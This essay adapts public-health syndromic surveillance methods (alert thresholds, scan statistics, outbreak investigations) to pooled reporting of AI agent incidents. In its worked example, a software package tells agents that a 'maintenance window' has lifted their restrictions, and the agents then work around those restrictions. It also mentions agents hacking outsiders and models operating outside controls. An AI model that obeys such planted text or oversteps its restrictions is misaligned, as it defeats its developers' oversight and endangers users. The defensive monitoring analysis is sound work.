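Researchers rarely know every real outbreak in a set of hospital data, so they test these methods by adding artificial outbreaks and checking which ones the software finds. Hutwagner and colleagues, who worked at CDC, did this with 56,000 simulated series. C1 detected 60% of outbreaks, C2 71% and C3 82%, and each raised no alarm on 95% to 97% of days without an outbreak. Hutwagner and colleagues concluded that methods with short baselines did about as well as methods that need years of data.

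Two later comparisons were less favourable. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, used real counts from nine emergency departments in King County, Washington, for four syndromes that averaged 60, 35, 10 and 2 visits a day. They created 310 artificial outbreaks, with between 5 and 50 extra cases spread over 1 to 32 days. They added each outbreak to each syndrome's counts, starting on every other day of 2004 in turn, which gave 226,920 datasets. To make the comparison fair, they set every method's threshold so that it raised one alert per 100 days on the original data.

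A regression with terms for weekday, month, holidays and trend detected 54% of the outbreaks, compared with 34% for C1, 39% for C2 and 36% for C3. C3's large lead in the CDC study seems to have come partly from raising more alerts, since the lead disappeared when every method had the same alert allowance.

Even the regression missed many rises in visits. When visits for influenza-like illness doubled for one day, from an average of 35 to 70, it raised an alert 84% of the time. When they rose by 20, or 57%, it did so only 46% of the time. It did much better with rare syndromes, usually raising an alert within a day or two. Jackson and colleagues observe that a clinician or an epidemiologist looking at a graph would probably notice big, sudden surges anyway, and that the regression missed the slow and moderate rises for which software is most needed.

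In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) simulated 16 kinds of English health data, with 100 seven-year runs of each. They added one short outbreak, in four sizes, to the last year of each run. False alarms differed widely between the methods, as the last column of the table shows.

| Method | Outbreaks detected, CDC study | Outbreaks detected, King County | Non-outbreak days with an alert, English study |
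|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 60% | 34% | 7.8% |
| C2 | 71% | 39% | 16.6% |
| C3 | 82% | 36% | 18.8% |
| King County regression | – | 54% | – |
| RAMMIE | – | – | 4.7% |
| Farrington Flexible | – | – | 1.9% |

For one series watched every day, a rate of 1.9% means about seven false alarms a year, and 18.8% means about 69. The English figures may overstate EARS's false alarm rate, because Noufaily and colleagues ran it on seven-day moving totals. Successive totals share six of their seven days, so they vary too little and produce a threshold that is too low. RAMMIE's rate may also be overstated, because the study counted alerts during simulated seasonal outbreaks, such as influenza, as false.

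RAMMIE was the most likely method to detect an outbreak at all, typically two or three days before Farrington Flexible. Farrington Flexible missed more small outbreaks, but after detecting one, it raised alerts on more of the remaining days. RAMMIE was faster because it used daily counts, while the other methods used weekly totals. If developers reported only once a week, most of that advantage would disappear, and Farrington's lower rate of false alarms would matter more in choosing between them.

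### What pooling gains and loses

Jackson and colleagues found that the same number of extra cases is much easier to detect in a small count than in a large one. Pooling counts from rival developers raises the baseline, which makes extra incidents at a single developer harder to detect. Pooling still helps when developers share the same problem.

Suppose incidents rise by 50% at every developer. The total goes from 50 to 75, an excess of 25, which is 3.5 times the Poisson standard deviation of 7.07. Developer A's count goes from 20 to 30, an excess of only 2.2 times its standard deviation of 4.47. If incidents instead triple at developer E alone, from 2.5 to 7.5, the total rises by 5, or 0.7 of its standard deviation.

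| Count | Usual weekly average | Excess if all rise by 50% | Excess if E alone triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 2.2 standard deviations | 0 |
| Developer B | 15 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Developer C | 7.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Developer D | 5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Developer E | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Total | 50 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

These are average excesses, and individual weeks will fall above or below them by chance. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the pooled total would trigger an alert in about two of every three weeks after the general rise, and A's own count in about one of every four. After the tripling at E, the pooled total would trigger an alert in fewer than 2% of weeks.

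For small counts, analysts should use exact Poisson probabilities instead of standard deviations. E averages 2.5 incidents a week, so three standard deviations above the average is 7.24, and a count of 8 raises an alert. If the counts followed a normal curve, they would exceed this threshold by chance in 0.135% of weeks. The exact probability of eight or more incidents is 0.42%, about three times as high, because a count can't fall below zero and its distribution has a longer upper tail. Keeping the false-alarm rate below 0.135% would require a threshold of nine. The approximation is better for the total of 50, but the true false-alarm rate is still slightly higher than 0.135%, at about 0.2%.

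A body that receives all five counts can monitor both the total and each separate series, though this produces a few more false alarms. It could also use the multivariate methods surveyed in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, which are designed to detect a rise across several series even when it is weak in each one.

### Scanning for clusters in space and time

Watching more combinations of places and dates makes it more likely that one will look unusual by chance. New York City's health department addressed this with a method that Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues developed in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2005). The method runs in free software called SaTScan.

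The software moves a cylindrical window across the map and the calendar. The cylinder's base is a circle of neighbourhoods, and its height is a number of days. In New York the radius was at most 5 kilometres and the height was one to seven days, always including the latest day. The software compares the observed cases with the number expected in each of thousands of overlapping cylinders.

For each cylinder it calculates a likelihood ratio. If the cylinder has c cases where μ were expected, out of C cases in the whole dataset, the ratio is:

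(c ÷ μ)^c × ((C − c) ÷ (C − μ))^(C − c)

A high ratio means a local excess explains the data much better than chance does. Only cylinders with more cases than expected are candidates for an outbreak, and the software picks the one with the highest ratio.

The best of thousands of cylinders will have a high ratio even in random data. To account for this, the software shuffles the dates among the cases, keeping every location and each day's total unchanged, and searches again for the best cylinder. It usually does this 999 times. If the real ratio is the tenth highest of the 1,000 results, its p-value is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, meaning that chance would produce a cluster at least this strong about 1% of the time. This p-value already accounts for the search through thousands of cylinders.

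Other scan statistics need to know how many people live in each area. The permutation version calculates the expected count from the cases alone:

expected cases = the area's share of all cases × total cases on that day

This would be useful if developers refused to disclose how much their products are used, because the calculation needs only incident counts. Suppose the five developers record 350 incidents over seven ordinary weeks, 17 of them at E, and then 55 in the eighth week, eight of them at E. E accounts for 25 of the 405 incidents over all eight weeks, so its expected count for the eighth week is 25 ÷ 405 × 55, or 3.4. The likelihood ratio for E in that week is about 10. Shuffled data would produce a ratio at least that high only a few percent of the time.

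But the method assumes that each developer's share of incidents stays constant unless something is wrong. If E's product suddenly became popular, its share would grow and the software would issue an alert even if each session was as safe as before. So the method works without usage data only while rivals grow at similar rates, and someone would still have to ask E about its traffic after an alert.

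The scan also misses a rise that happens everywhere at once. If incidents go up by 50% at every developer, E's average becomes 3.75 out of 75, which is still 5%, so the scan raises no alarm. Kulldorff and colleagues warn that it can miss citywide outbreaks for the same reason, and they recommend also using methods that track the total. This weakness is serious for AI because the main reason to pool counts is to detect causes that developers share.

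In New York, the scan did well at detecting outbreaks that began locally. Kulldorff and colleagues ran it on a year of emergency visits for diarrhoea, as if they were monitoring them day by day. On 9 February 2002, the scan found 63 visits over two days in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where 34.7 were expected. Diarrhoea then rose sharply across the city, probably because of rotavirus. Of the five strongest signals reported, four were likely early local signs of citywide outbreaks.

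Missing reports can produce false clusters. The first trials in New York raised several strong alerts because hospitals had not sent complete data. Similarly, if developer A skipped a week, the total would fall to 30 and E's expected count would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, so E would look worse even though its own count had not changed. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues) also warns that a large cluster can come from a drop in disease or testing elsewhere.

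The "places" can be categories instead of locations on a map. New York's analysts gave each type of Salmonella an arbitrary location and searched for types that were increasing faster than the rest. Analysts of AI incidents could do the same with model versions, products or kinds of incident.

### Counting false alarms

If five developers each reported ten categories of incident for each of 20 products, there would be 1,000 weekly series. If each series had a 0.135% chance of passing a threshold of three standard deviations, there would be about 1.35 false alarms a week, or 70 a year, even though the threshold seems strict for any one series. England's syndromic surveillance service analyses more than 12,000 series a day, so the same calculation gives about 16 false alarms a day. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and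 colleagues, 2019) reports that the service in practice gets about 100 alarms of all kinds a day.

The figure of 1.35 also depends on having enough incidents in each series. If the developers' 50 weekly incidents are spread evenly over 1,000 series, each series averages 0.05, and a threshold three standard deviations above that is 0.72. A single incident would therefore raise an alert, and there would be about 49 alerts in an ordinary week. Calculating the threshold from exact Poisson probabilities raises it to two incidents in the same series, which reduces the alerts to about 1.2 a week.

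One way to control false alarms is to make every threshold stricter, but that also hides real rises. Another is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of alerts that are false. Under the usual procedure, named after the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, analysts rank all 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false share at or below 10%, they find the largest rank that satisfies:

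p-value ≤ rank × 0.10 ÷ 1,000

They then raise an alert for that series and every one ranked above it. If only one series looks unusual, its p-value must be 0.0001 or less to trigger an alert, which corresponds to about 3.7 standard deviations. If 20 series look unusual in the same week, p-values up to 0.002 trigger alerts, a slightly looser standard than three standard deviations. In a week when nothing is wrong, the chance of any alert is about 10%, so false alarms would occur in about five weeks a year instead of most weeks.

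This works better for a problem that appears in many products at once, where each series adds to the evidence from the others, than for a serious fault in one small product. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* combines false-discovery control with a CUSUM that adds up counts from neighbouring regions, and successfully applies it to a Salmonella outbreak in 2011.

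In New York, Levin-Rector and colleagues express an alarm threshold as a recurrence interval, the average number of days between signals that chance alone would produce. They calculate it by dividing 1 by the p-value of a daily test. The usual cut-off of p < 0.05 has an interval of 20 days and would produce about 18 false signals a year for each disease, so they use a minimum of 100 days. A custodian with a small staff could start with the number of false alarms it has time to investigate and calculate the threshold from that.

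Different series can have different thresholds. A threshold of two standard deviations would cause far too many false alarms across 1,000 series, but slightly more than one a year if applied only to the pooled total. It would also catch the 50% rise in nearly nine weeks out of ten, compared with two out of three at three standard deviations. A lower threshold for the total is probably worth the extra work, because a shared problem is easiest to see there.

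### When a new model breaks the baseline

All these methods assume that past weeks show what a normal week looks like, but new AI models regularly break that assumption. A five-year baseline is impossible for now, because ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. Short baselines are also a problem. If each of the five developers released a major model every three months, a seven-week baseline would usually contain two or three releases.

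C1 can miss a rise in incidents that follows a safety improvement. Suppose the total averages 50 for four weeks, then falls to 30 for three weeks after several developers release safer agents. C1's baseline now mixes the two levels, with a mean of 41.4 and a standard deviation of 10.7 even if the counts don't vary otherwise. The threshold is 73.5, so incidents could climb back to 50 without an alert. If the total had always averaged 30, a Poisson threshold would be 46.

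A more dangerous model makes the incident count jump, which may raise an alert for a week or two. The alerts stop as the high weeks enter the baseline, and after seven weeks the new level counts as normal. This also happens when the count rises because a better monitor notices more of the same incidents.

Health departments have faced similar breaks when laboratories adopted a more sensitive test, and Levin-Rector and colleagues advise starting the baseline after such a change. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes how researchers in Brazil chose EARS with baselines of eight and 12 weeks because COVID-19 had disrupted the longer record. Restarting the baseline after each model release would give analysts comparable data, but they would have little basis for an alert in the model's first weeks, when new faults may be most likely to appear.

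Another remedy is to keep unusual weeks out of the baseline. Dórea, McEwen and colleagues (2013), in *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data*, did this with tests on cattle in Ontario. When a count raised an alert, their software stored the threshold value in the baseline instead of the count. They tested this correction on pairs of simulated outbreaks ten days apart. A method resembling C1 lost 24.3% of its sensitivity in the second outbreak without the correction, and 12.6% with it. The correction works for outbreaks that end, but after a permanent change, such as a new monitor, it could keep raising alerts long after the reason is known.

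Analysts could also add a regression term that lets the expected count jump at each release. That would remove the effect of a new monitor, but it would also remove the effect of a faulty model. A hospital analyst can correct for a new laboratory test this way because the test doesn't cause the illness, whereas an AI release may cause the incidents being counted.

A developer that runs the old and new versions side by side for a while can compare them directly, without a historical baseline. Suppose the old version has 10 incidents in 20 million sessions and the new one has 12 in 10 million. If both were equally safe, the new version should have about a third of the 22 incidents, or about seven. It would have 12 or more by chance only about 3% of the time. The comparison requires session counts for each version and the same monitor on both, and it can still mislead if the first people to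 switch give the new version harder tasks.

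## Investigating an alert, and what the public-health record shows

In public health, finding out why a count has risen has often taken longer than noticing the rise. Most alerts in the published field studies led to nothing, so investigating them is a large part of a surveillance system's cost.

### How New York City investigated its alerts

In the years after 2001, an analyst and a doctor at New York City's health department reviewed the alerts every day and decided how far to investigate each one. *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals* (Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues, 2004) describes the steps. Staff began with the line list, a table with one row for each emergency department visit included in the count. They checked it for duplicate entries, typing errors and coding errors, then compared the patients' ages, home areas, arrival times and complaints.

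If the rise still looked real, staff checked whether ambulance calls or medicine sales had gone up too. They telephoned the hospitals and tried to reach the doctors who had seen the patients the day before. Some hospitals could send a log of complaints from midnight to midday, which showed whether the rise was continuing. In the most worrying cases, staff read medical charts, called patients at home and collected samples for the laboratory. They could stop investigating at any point, and often the count fell back the next day.

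One investigation began in March 2003, days after the World Health Organization warned of an unexplained pneumonia later identified as severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The software detected 23 fever visits at two hospitals serving a mainly Asian neighbourhood, compared with an expected 7.4. A doctor from the department tried to call 16 patients and reached five, all of whom were getting better. One of them had gone to hospital because of news reports about SARS. Staff also read 16 medical records and found no link between the patients. The department concluded that SARS was not spreading there but never learned what caused the rise.

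Laboratory tests could identify the cause of an alert, but they were slow. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues, 2005) describes an alert in February 2004, when the city had 1,803 emergency visits for vomiting over two days, compared with an expected 1,487. The department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics and received samples from ten children, but many of the samples were unusable. Four of the five samples that reached the state's virus laboratory contained norovirus. The results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alert.

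Investigating an alert requires a way to trace the count back to the patients' records. In December 2002 a nursing home told the department that 80 of its residents had a stomach illness and that 15 had gone to a hospital in the surveillance system. The system had shown no sign of this. When staff opened the charts, they found that the hospital had been copying the ambulance crew's call type, such as "sick" or "multiple casualty incident", into the field for the patient's complaint. The software could not sort those words into any syndrome, and staff could not have found the mistake from the counts alone.

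The health department doesn't need to hold the records itself. In a national demonstration programme that began soon after 2001, health plans sent only daily counts by syndrome and area, and gave details of individual patients when a public health agency asked for them. *Syndromic surveillance using minimum transfer of identifiable data* calls this a main feature of the design.

### What the alerts turned out to be

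Balter and colleagues reviewed all 236 alerts for vomiting or diarrhoea that occurred in New York between November 2001 and August 2004, about seven a month. Staff documented investigations of only 20 of them, though they may have looked into others informally.

Of the 236 alerts, 98 were citywide, and three quarters of those came during the annual norovirus and rotavirus seasons. One citywide alert followed the August 2003 blackout, when food spoiled in warm refrigerators, and the department believed it reflected a real rise in illness. The other 138 alerts were for particular neighbourhoods or hospitals, and investigators linked none of them to an outbreak.

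Over the same period, the department learned through other means of 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that each made more than ten people ill. The syndromic system detected none of them. In 36 of the outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so no threshold would have helped.

A school outbreak shows how the system could miss a large group of patients. About 150 children fell ill, and 65 went to one emergency department, which did not yet send data to the city. Balter and colleagues later obtained its records and ran the software on them. The software found six diarrhoea cases in the school's ZIP code where it expected 0.2, but a cluster that small would probably not have prompted an investigation. The software had divided the children between two syndromes, vomiting and diarrhoea, and mixed them with patients of all ages. Analysing children aged 5 to 17 separately produced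 a much stronger signal, but running every combination of four age groups and three gastrointestinal categories would have added 296 alerts a year.

A later evaluation covered clinics in parts of California, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Texas. *Evaluating Syndromic Signals from Ambulatory Care Data in Four States* (Yih, Fuller and colleagues, 2007), an interim report, described ten signals from the first eight months, none of which was of concern to the health departments. The most statistically unusual was a cluster of 38 skin lesions in Massachusetts, where 15 were expected, and these were tick bites. The system tracked ten syndromes in four areas, with a threshold that chance alone would cross about once a year for each syndrome in each area. At that rate, chance would produce about 27 signals in eight months, so it could explain all ten.

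*Evaluating real-time syndromic surveillance signals from ambulatory care data in four states* (2010) reported slightly better final results. Of 17 signals, two came from real clusters of chickenpox, six were plausible but unconfirmed, six were spurious, and health departments did not investigate the remaining three. The positive predictive value was therefore 12%, or 47% if all six plausible signals were real. Neither cluster was of public health interest. But the median investigation took only 50 minutes, and the evaluators considered the number of false alarms reasonable.

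| System | Alerts or signals | Confirmed | Outbreaks known from other sources | Of those, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, stomach illness, 2001–2004 | 236 | Seasonal rises and one after a blackout; no local outbreaks | 49 | 0 |
| Four US areas, 2007–2008 | 17 | 2 | 124 | 0 |
| Rural China, 15 months | 40 | 5 | – | – |

*A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* is the source of the Chinese figures, which varied sharply by province. All four signals in Hubei were real outbreaks, and all came from one primary school's reports. Jiangxi had 36 signals and one confirmed outbreak. A single predictive value for the whole system, 12.5%, would hide how reliable that one school was.

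The systematic review *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) examined 18 studies and found no conclusive evidence that the method works for that purpose. Sensitivity was below 50% in the studies of past outbreaks that reported it, but above 70% in simulations. Simulated patients always go to a hospital that reports and always have their complaint recorded, which may explain part of the gap.

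### The argument over whether it is worth the effort

Sceptics raised these problems early. The epidemiologist Arthur Reingold titled a 2003 article *If Syndromic Surveillance Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, and a year later the statistician Michael Stoto and two co-authors asked in another title whether it was worth the effort. In an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Stoto (2005) calculated that if each of about 3,000 US counties ran one system, and each system raised a false alarm once in a thousand days, there would be three false alarms a day nationally. The essay also described a simulation using a typical hospital's data, in which nine extra cases of flu-like illness over two days, three times the daily average, had only about a 50% chance of raising an alert. A larger outbreak might be obvious anyway, as Jackson and colleagues also observed later.

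Stoto also pointed out that if a hospital has 55 cases where it expected 50, nobody can tell which five are extra, so investigators have to look at all 55. New York estimated that its system cost $150,000 a year, including routine follow-up. The proposed federal budget for 2005 included more than $100 million for BioSense, not counting the cost of responding to its alarms.

Stoto also described a more encouraging test. Four research teams ran their software on data from five metropolitan areas, and each team's best method found all eight respiratory outbreaks, with a false alarm every two to six weeks. But another team had picked out those outbreaks from the data beforehand, so the test probably left out any that were too small to show up in the data. By contrast, doctors, schools and nursing homes had reported New York's 49 outbreaks, most of which sent few patients to emergency departments.

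The better defence of syndromic surveillance is that health departments found uses for it other than detecting outbreaks early. Thomas, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, interviewed staff at six American health departments that had used it for more than ten years. All six said it was not routinely useful for early detection, although one had found a foodborne outbreak that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. Five used it to follow influenza, and two of them had seen surges several days before their established systems showed them. All six used it to track drug overdoses, for which they often had no other timely data.

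Surveillance data can also be useful when they show no rise in cases. During a political convention in Denver in 2008, a sensor detected an organism that could be a biological weapon. Health officials checked emergency visits, found no rise in the relevant symptoms, and avoided a large decontamination effort. In *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems*, Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019) report similar uses in England during heatwaves, air pollution and the 2012 Olympics. They also used the data to follow the fall in stomach illness after England introduced a rotavirus vaccine. They helped run the service, so they are hardly neutral, but they concede that few such systems could detect a handful of early cases from a biological attack.

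The vaping injuries of 2019 followed the same pattern. Doctors in Wisconsin and Illinois noticed young patients with severe lung damage, and the CDC then used emergency records to show that related visits had risen sharply from June. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, England's service could see that people were avoiding hospitals. In both cases, those analysing the data already knew what to look for.

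In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends to get earlier warning of influenza from data it already had, the number of searches on related topics. Its estimates tracked CDC's figures well at first, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that they had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. Likely reasons included news coverage, which made healthy people search for influenza, and changes to Google's search engine, such as suggested search terms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. An AI developer's incident log is also a by-product of a service that the company keeps changing, so analysts would have to check it regularly against something else, such as a hand-reviewed sample of sessions.

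Research published since then has not settled the argument. *Syndromic Surveillance – Review on Different Practices Performance, and Added Value for Public Health* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2025) is favourable, reporting that in many studies the data identified outbreaks two to 14 days before laboratories did, but it is a narrative review without a formal protocol for choosing studies. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled results from several kinds of warning system and estimated that 36% of alerts were real, with a plausible range of 14% to 66%. Even that range may be too narrow. The individual results include 5.6% for community reports of Ebola in Sierra Leone and 95.3% for a text-message system in Yemen, which are too different for an average to mean much. One of the paper's tables also cites a "Conversation History",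 apparently left over from a chatbot.

The public-health evidence for syndromic surveillance is stronger for tracking known problems than for discovering unknown ones, and stronger for detecting widespread rises than local ones. A similar system for AI incidents would probably miss a fault that affects ten customers of one company.

### Investigating an alert at five AI developers

Suppose developers A to E report 70 incidents in a week instead of the usual 50. The custodian's alert threshold is two standard deviations above the usual total, or about 64, so the increase triggers an alert. Because reports rose at all five companies, the custodian contacts all of them. If only E's count had tripled, only E would need to open its records.

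The custodian first asks each company whether its monitor, definitions or usage have changed. None have, but company A finds that it logged five incidents twice. The corrected total is 65, still just above the threshold.

Each company then sends a line list, which gives the time of every incident, the product, the model version, the restriction involved, how the company noticed it, and any outside web page or software package that the agent had just read. The list leaves out customers' names and the text of their conversations. It has to cover all 65 incidents, because nobody knows which 15 are extra.

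| Developer | Usual weekly average | This week, corrected | Incidents after reading the same package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| C | 7.5 | 10 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| E | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 65 | 18 |

In 18 of the incidents, the agent had just read the same free software package. Staff at each company check their own records of those sessions and find, in the package's instructions, a statement that a "maintenance window" has lifted agents' restrictions. Meanwhile, the custodian looks for similar cases in public posts and asks companies that host agents whether they have seen any.

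Testing the cause could be much faster than it was for norovirus, because a developer can rerun a session with and without the suspect sentence. If the agent works around the restriction in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and 1 of 20 without it, the cause is fairly clear within hours. The developer can only do this if it kept enough of the session to repeat it, which it may not have done for customers who asked it to store nothing.

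A reasonable timetable might look like this:

| Time after the alert | Step | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Check for errors and changes in use | The custodian sees only counts |
| Two days | Compare line lists | Named analysts at the custodian see one row per incident |
| Three days | Read the 18 sessions | Each developer's own staff, with a custodian's investigator if the case is serious |
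| Four days | Rerun the sessions | Each developer's staff, who send the custodian the results |

The companies' rivals would never see the line lists. Whether a custodian could insist on seeing the sessions is a legal question.

How soon to act should depend on how much disruption the action would cause. A warning to other developers causes little, so the custodian could send one on the second day, when the package is only a suspected cause. New York did something similar in November 2002, when it told doctors about a rise in stomach illness and asked them to order more tests. A patch that makes agents ignore the sentence should probably wait for the rerun, since a hasty patch could break legitimate work. Stopping agents from installing any outside software would disrupt many customers, so a developer would want strong evidence or a serious threat to justify it. After any of these steps,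 the weekly count would help show whether the problem was going away, as similar counts did for England's rotavirus vaccine.

If the line lists had shown nothing in common, the sensible response would have been to wait for the next week's count, because a total of 65 would sometimes occur by chance.

If the custodian had no way to get back to the records, it could tell the five companies only that reported incidents were up by 40%. Each could search its own log, but E would find four incidents, one of them involving a package it had no reason to suspect. Even B, with six incidents involving that package, might think the problem was in its own product. Someone would have to put the companies' details together to see a common cause. The custodian also could not have discovered A's double counting, or learned that a rise was the AI equivalent of tick bites.

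Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on an alert. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, only 36% of Ontario's syndromic systems had a protocol for responding to what they found, according to *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic*. At the London Olympics, by contrast, a scientist scored each statistical alarm, and a senior epidemiologist then assessed those that still seemed important. *Novel public health risk assessment process developed to support syndromic surveillance* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2016) reports that this reduced 4,118 alarms over ten weeks to 122 alerts for the Games' incident directors, or fewer than two a day.

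A custodian should also give people a phone number to call, so that an engineer who sees something strange can report it without waiting for the next count. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* describes a county in New York State where, over nine months, telephone calls from emergency staff revealed several unusual events.

### How to judge such a system

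CDC's 2004 framework for evaluating early-detection systems emphasises timeliness, sensitivity and predictive value. A custodian for AI incidents would also need to know how much time and money it took to investigate its alerts, and whether anyone used them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example from public health |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Days from the start of a rise to the first action, compared with when people would otherwise have known | More than five weeks for New York's norovirus results |
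| Positive predictive value | Real problems found ÷ alerts | 2 of 17 in the four-state evaluation |
| Completeness | Known problems that raised an alert ÷ all known problems | 0 of 49 in New York |
| Cost per useful alert | Running costs plus investigation costs ÷ useful alerts | New York's system cost about $150,000 a year |
| Decisions changed | Warnings, fixes and restrictions that the data prompted or prevented | Denver avoided a decontamination effort |

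Timeliness has to include the wait for the data. If the bad package appears on a Monday and developers report weekly, the custodian receives the first counts seven days later and could send its warning around the ninth day. The system is useful only if nobody would have identified the package sooner without it.

Completeness also depends on how many reporters take part. During Balter and colleagues' study, New York's system went from covering about 57% of the city's emergency visits to covering 90%, but it still did not include the hospital that treated the 65 schoolchildren. For AI, the custodian should publish the share of agent sessions that its reporters cover, including an estimate for open models that nobody monitors.

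Predictive value can mislead if the custodian looks at it alone. Suppose the system costs $1 million a year to run and each investigation costs $20,000. If it produces ten alerts and two are useful, the predictive value is 20% and each useful alert costs $600,000. If a lower threshold produces 20 alerts and three are useful, the predictive value falls to 15%, but the cost per useful alert also falls, to about $467,000, because most of the expense is fixed. Whether either cost is worth paying depends on how much harm the warnings prevent, which is much harder to estimate.

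To calculate any of this, the custodian has to record the outcome of every alert, including the ones it ignores. It should also define a "useful" alert beforehand, for example as one that led a developer to change something within a month. Otherwise staff may be tempted to count every plausible story as a success.

A year without alerts is the hardest result to judge. Stoto argued that a system can reassure people only if someone has shown that it detects the kind of outbreak they are worried about. A custodian could test its system by asking developers to plant harmless staged incidents in their logs, on dates its analysts don't know, and counting how many of the staged rises the analysts catch.

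## Why a developer may not report as a hospital does

The five hypothetical developers could trace their incidents to one software package because each had counted its own cases and reported the number honestly. Hospitals routinely send their data to health departments, but a developer has commercial reasons to withhold its figures and also a reason not to look for incidents.

### Why hospitals report

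The hospital that treats the man with fever and a cough did not give him influenza, so nobody will conclude that it is dangerous if his county has 52 such visits instead of 30. It would have more to hide if the health department were counting infections that patients caught in the hospital. Reporting also takes little extra work, because staff write down his complaint for the doctors and software forwards a copy. The health department applies the case definition, so the hospital doesn't decide whether he counts as a case.

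Hospitals also lose money if they don't take part. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Under its 2010 rules, a hospital met the syndromic surveillance measure by testing at least once whether its software could send the data, according to a CDC fact sheet. For some years hospitals could choose which public-health data to report. Syndromic reporting became compulsory in January 2022, when CMS's *Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program for Eligible Hospitals and Critical Access Hospitals* listed it as a required measure. A hospital must be in "active engagement" with a public health agency to submit data from its emergency department, unless it qualifies for an exclusion. Hospitals must still report to CMS on this and other measures every year through an online form.

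Most hospitals that fail to meet the programme's requirements lose three quarters of that year's increase in their Medicare rates for inpatient care. If rates were due to rise by 3%, theirs would rise by 0.75%. A hospital with $100 million in such payments would lose $2.25 million. The amount doesn't depend on what the data show, such as how many patients had a fever.

Over half of American hospitals could already send syndromic data electronically in 2012, and many more facilities joined the national programme later. The payment rules probably helped, though their effect is hard to separate from that of better software or state reporting laws. Money was one obstacle, but some hospital leaders had also been reluctant to send BioSense their data directly.

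### What a count could cost a developer

The 20 incidents that developer A reports are failures of its own agents. Customers may read the counts as a safety ranking and conclude that A is eight times as dangerous as E, which reports 2.5, although both have the same rate per session. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures publicly because of commercial sensitivity and the risk to their reputation.

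Investors would also read the figures. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One is that misaligned models could undermine the company's own research or operate outside its controls. Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Ranking poorly in a table of incidents could plausibly have the same effect on customers.

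Comparing developers fairly requires the number of sessions as well as the number of incidents, but session counts show how much business each company has. If the five developers published theirs every week, developer A could track the growth of developer E's new product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests avoiding this by giving sensitive commercial information only to the government. The report considers the risk small if the government keeps the data secure.

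Developers guard other competitive information even when they have invited evaluators in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

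A developer also has some freedom to decide what its incidents mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The explanation may have been partly right, since the tests were misconfigured. But if a developer could leave out every incident with an innocent explanation, its count would mean very little. The draft categories for agents partly avoid this problem by counting what the agent did, whatever the cause.

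Openness can also help a company's reputation. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted to several embarrassing mistakes, including a case of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for this, assuming it hadn't left out anything worse. Amodei argues that a leading company raises the standard for the whole industry by behaving responsibly. Openness may help a company that publishes a long, frank document for specialists to read with care, but it would probably help less with a weekly number that most people would see without any explanation.

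### The penalty for looking harder

Developers usually own the monitors that find their incidents. Suppose developer B's agents cause 37.5 incidents a week. B's monitor finds 40% of them, so B reports 15. B then buys a monitor that finds 80%, so it reports 30.

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents at B each week | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Share that B finds | 40% | 80% |
| Incidents B reports | 15 | 30 |
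| Reported incidents per million sessions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total for all five developers | 50 | 65 |

Actual harm has not increased, and B's users are probably safer because B can now fix faults it used to miss. Yet B appears twice as dangerous as its rivals, which still report 0.5 per million. B has also pushed the pooled total just past the alert threshold of 64, so it may have to explain itself to the custodian.

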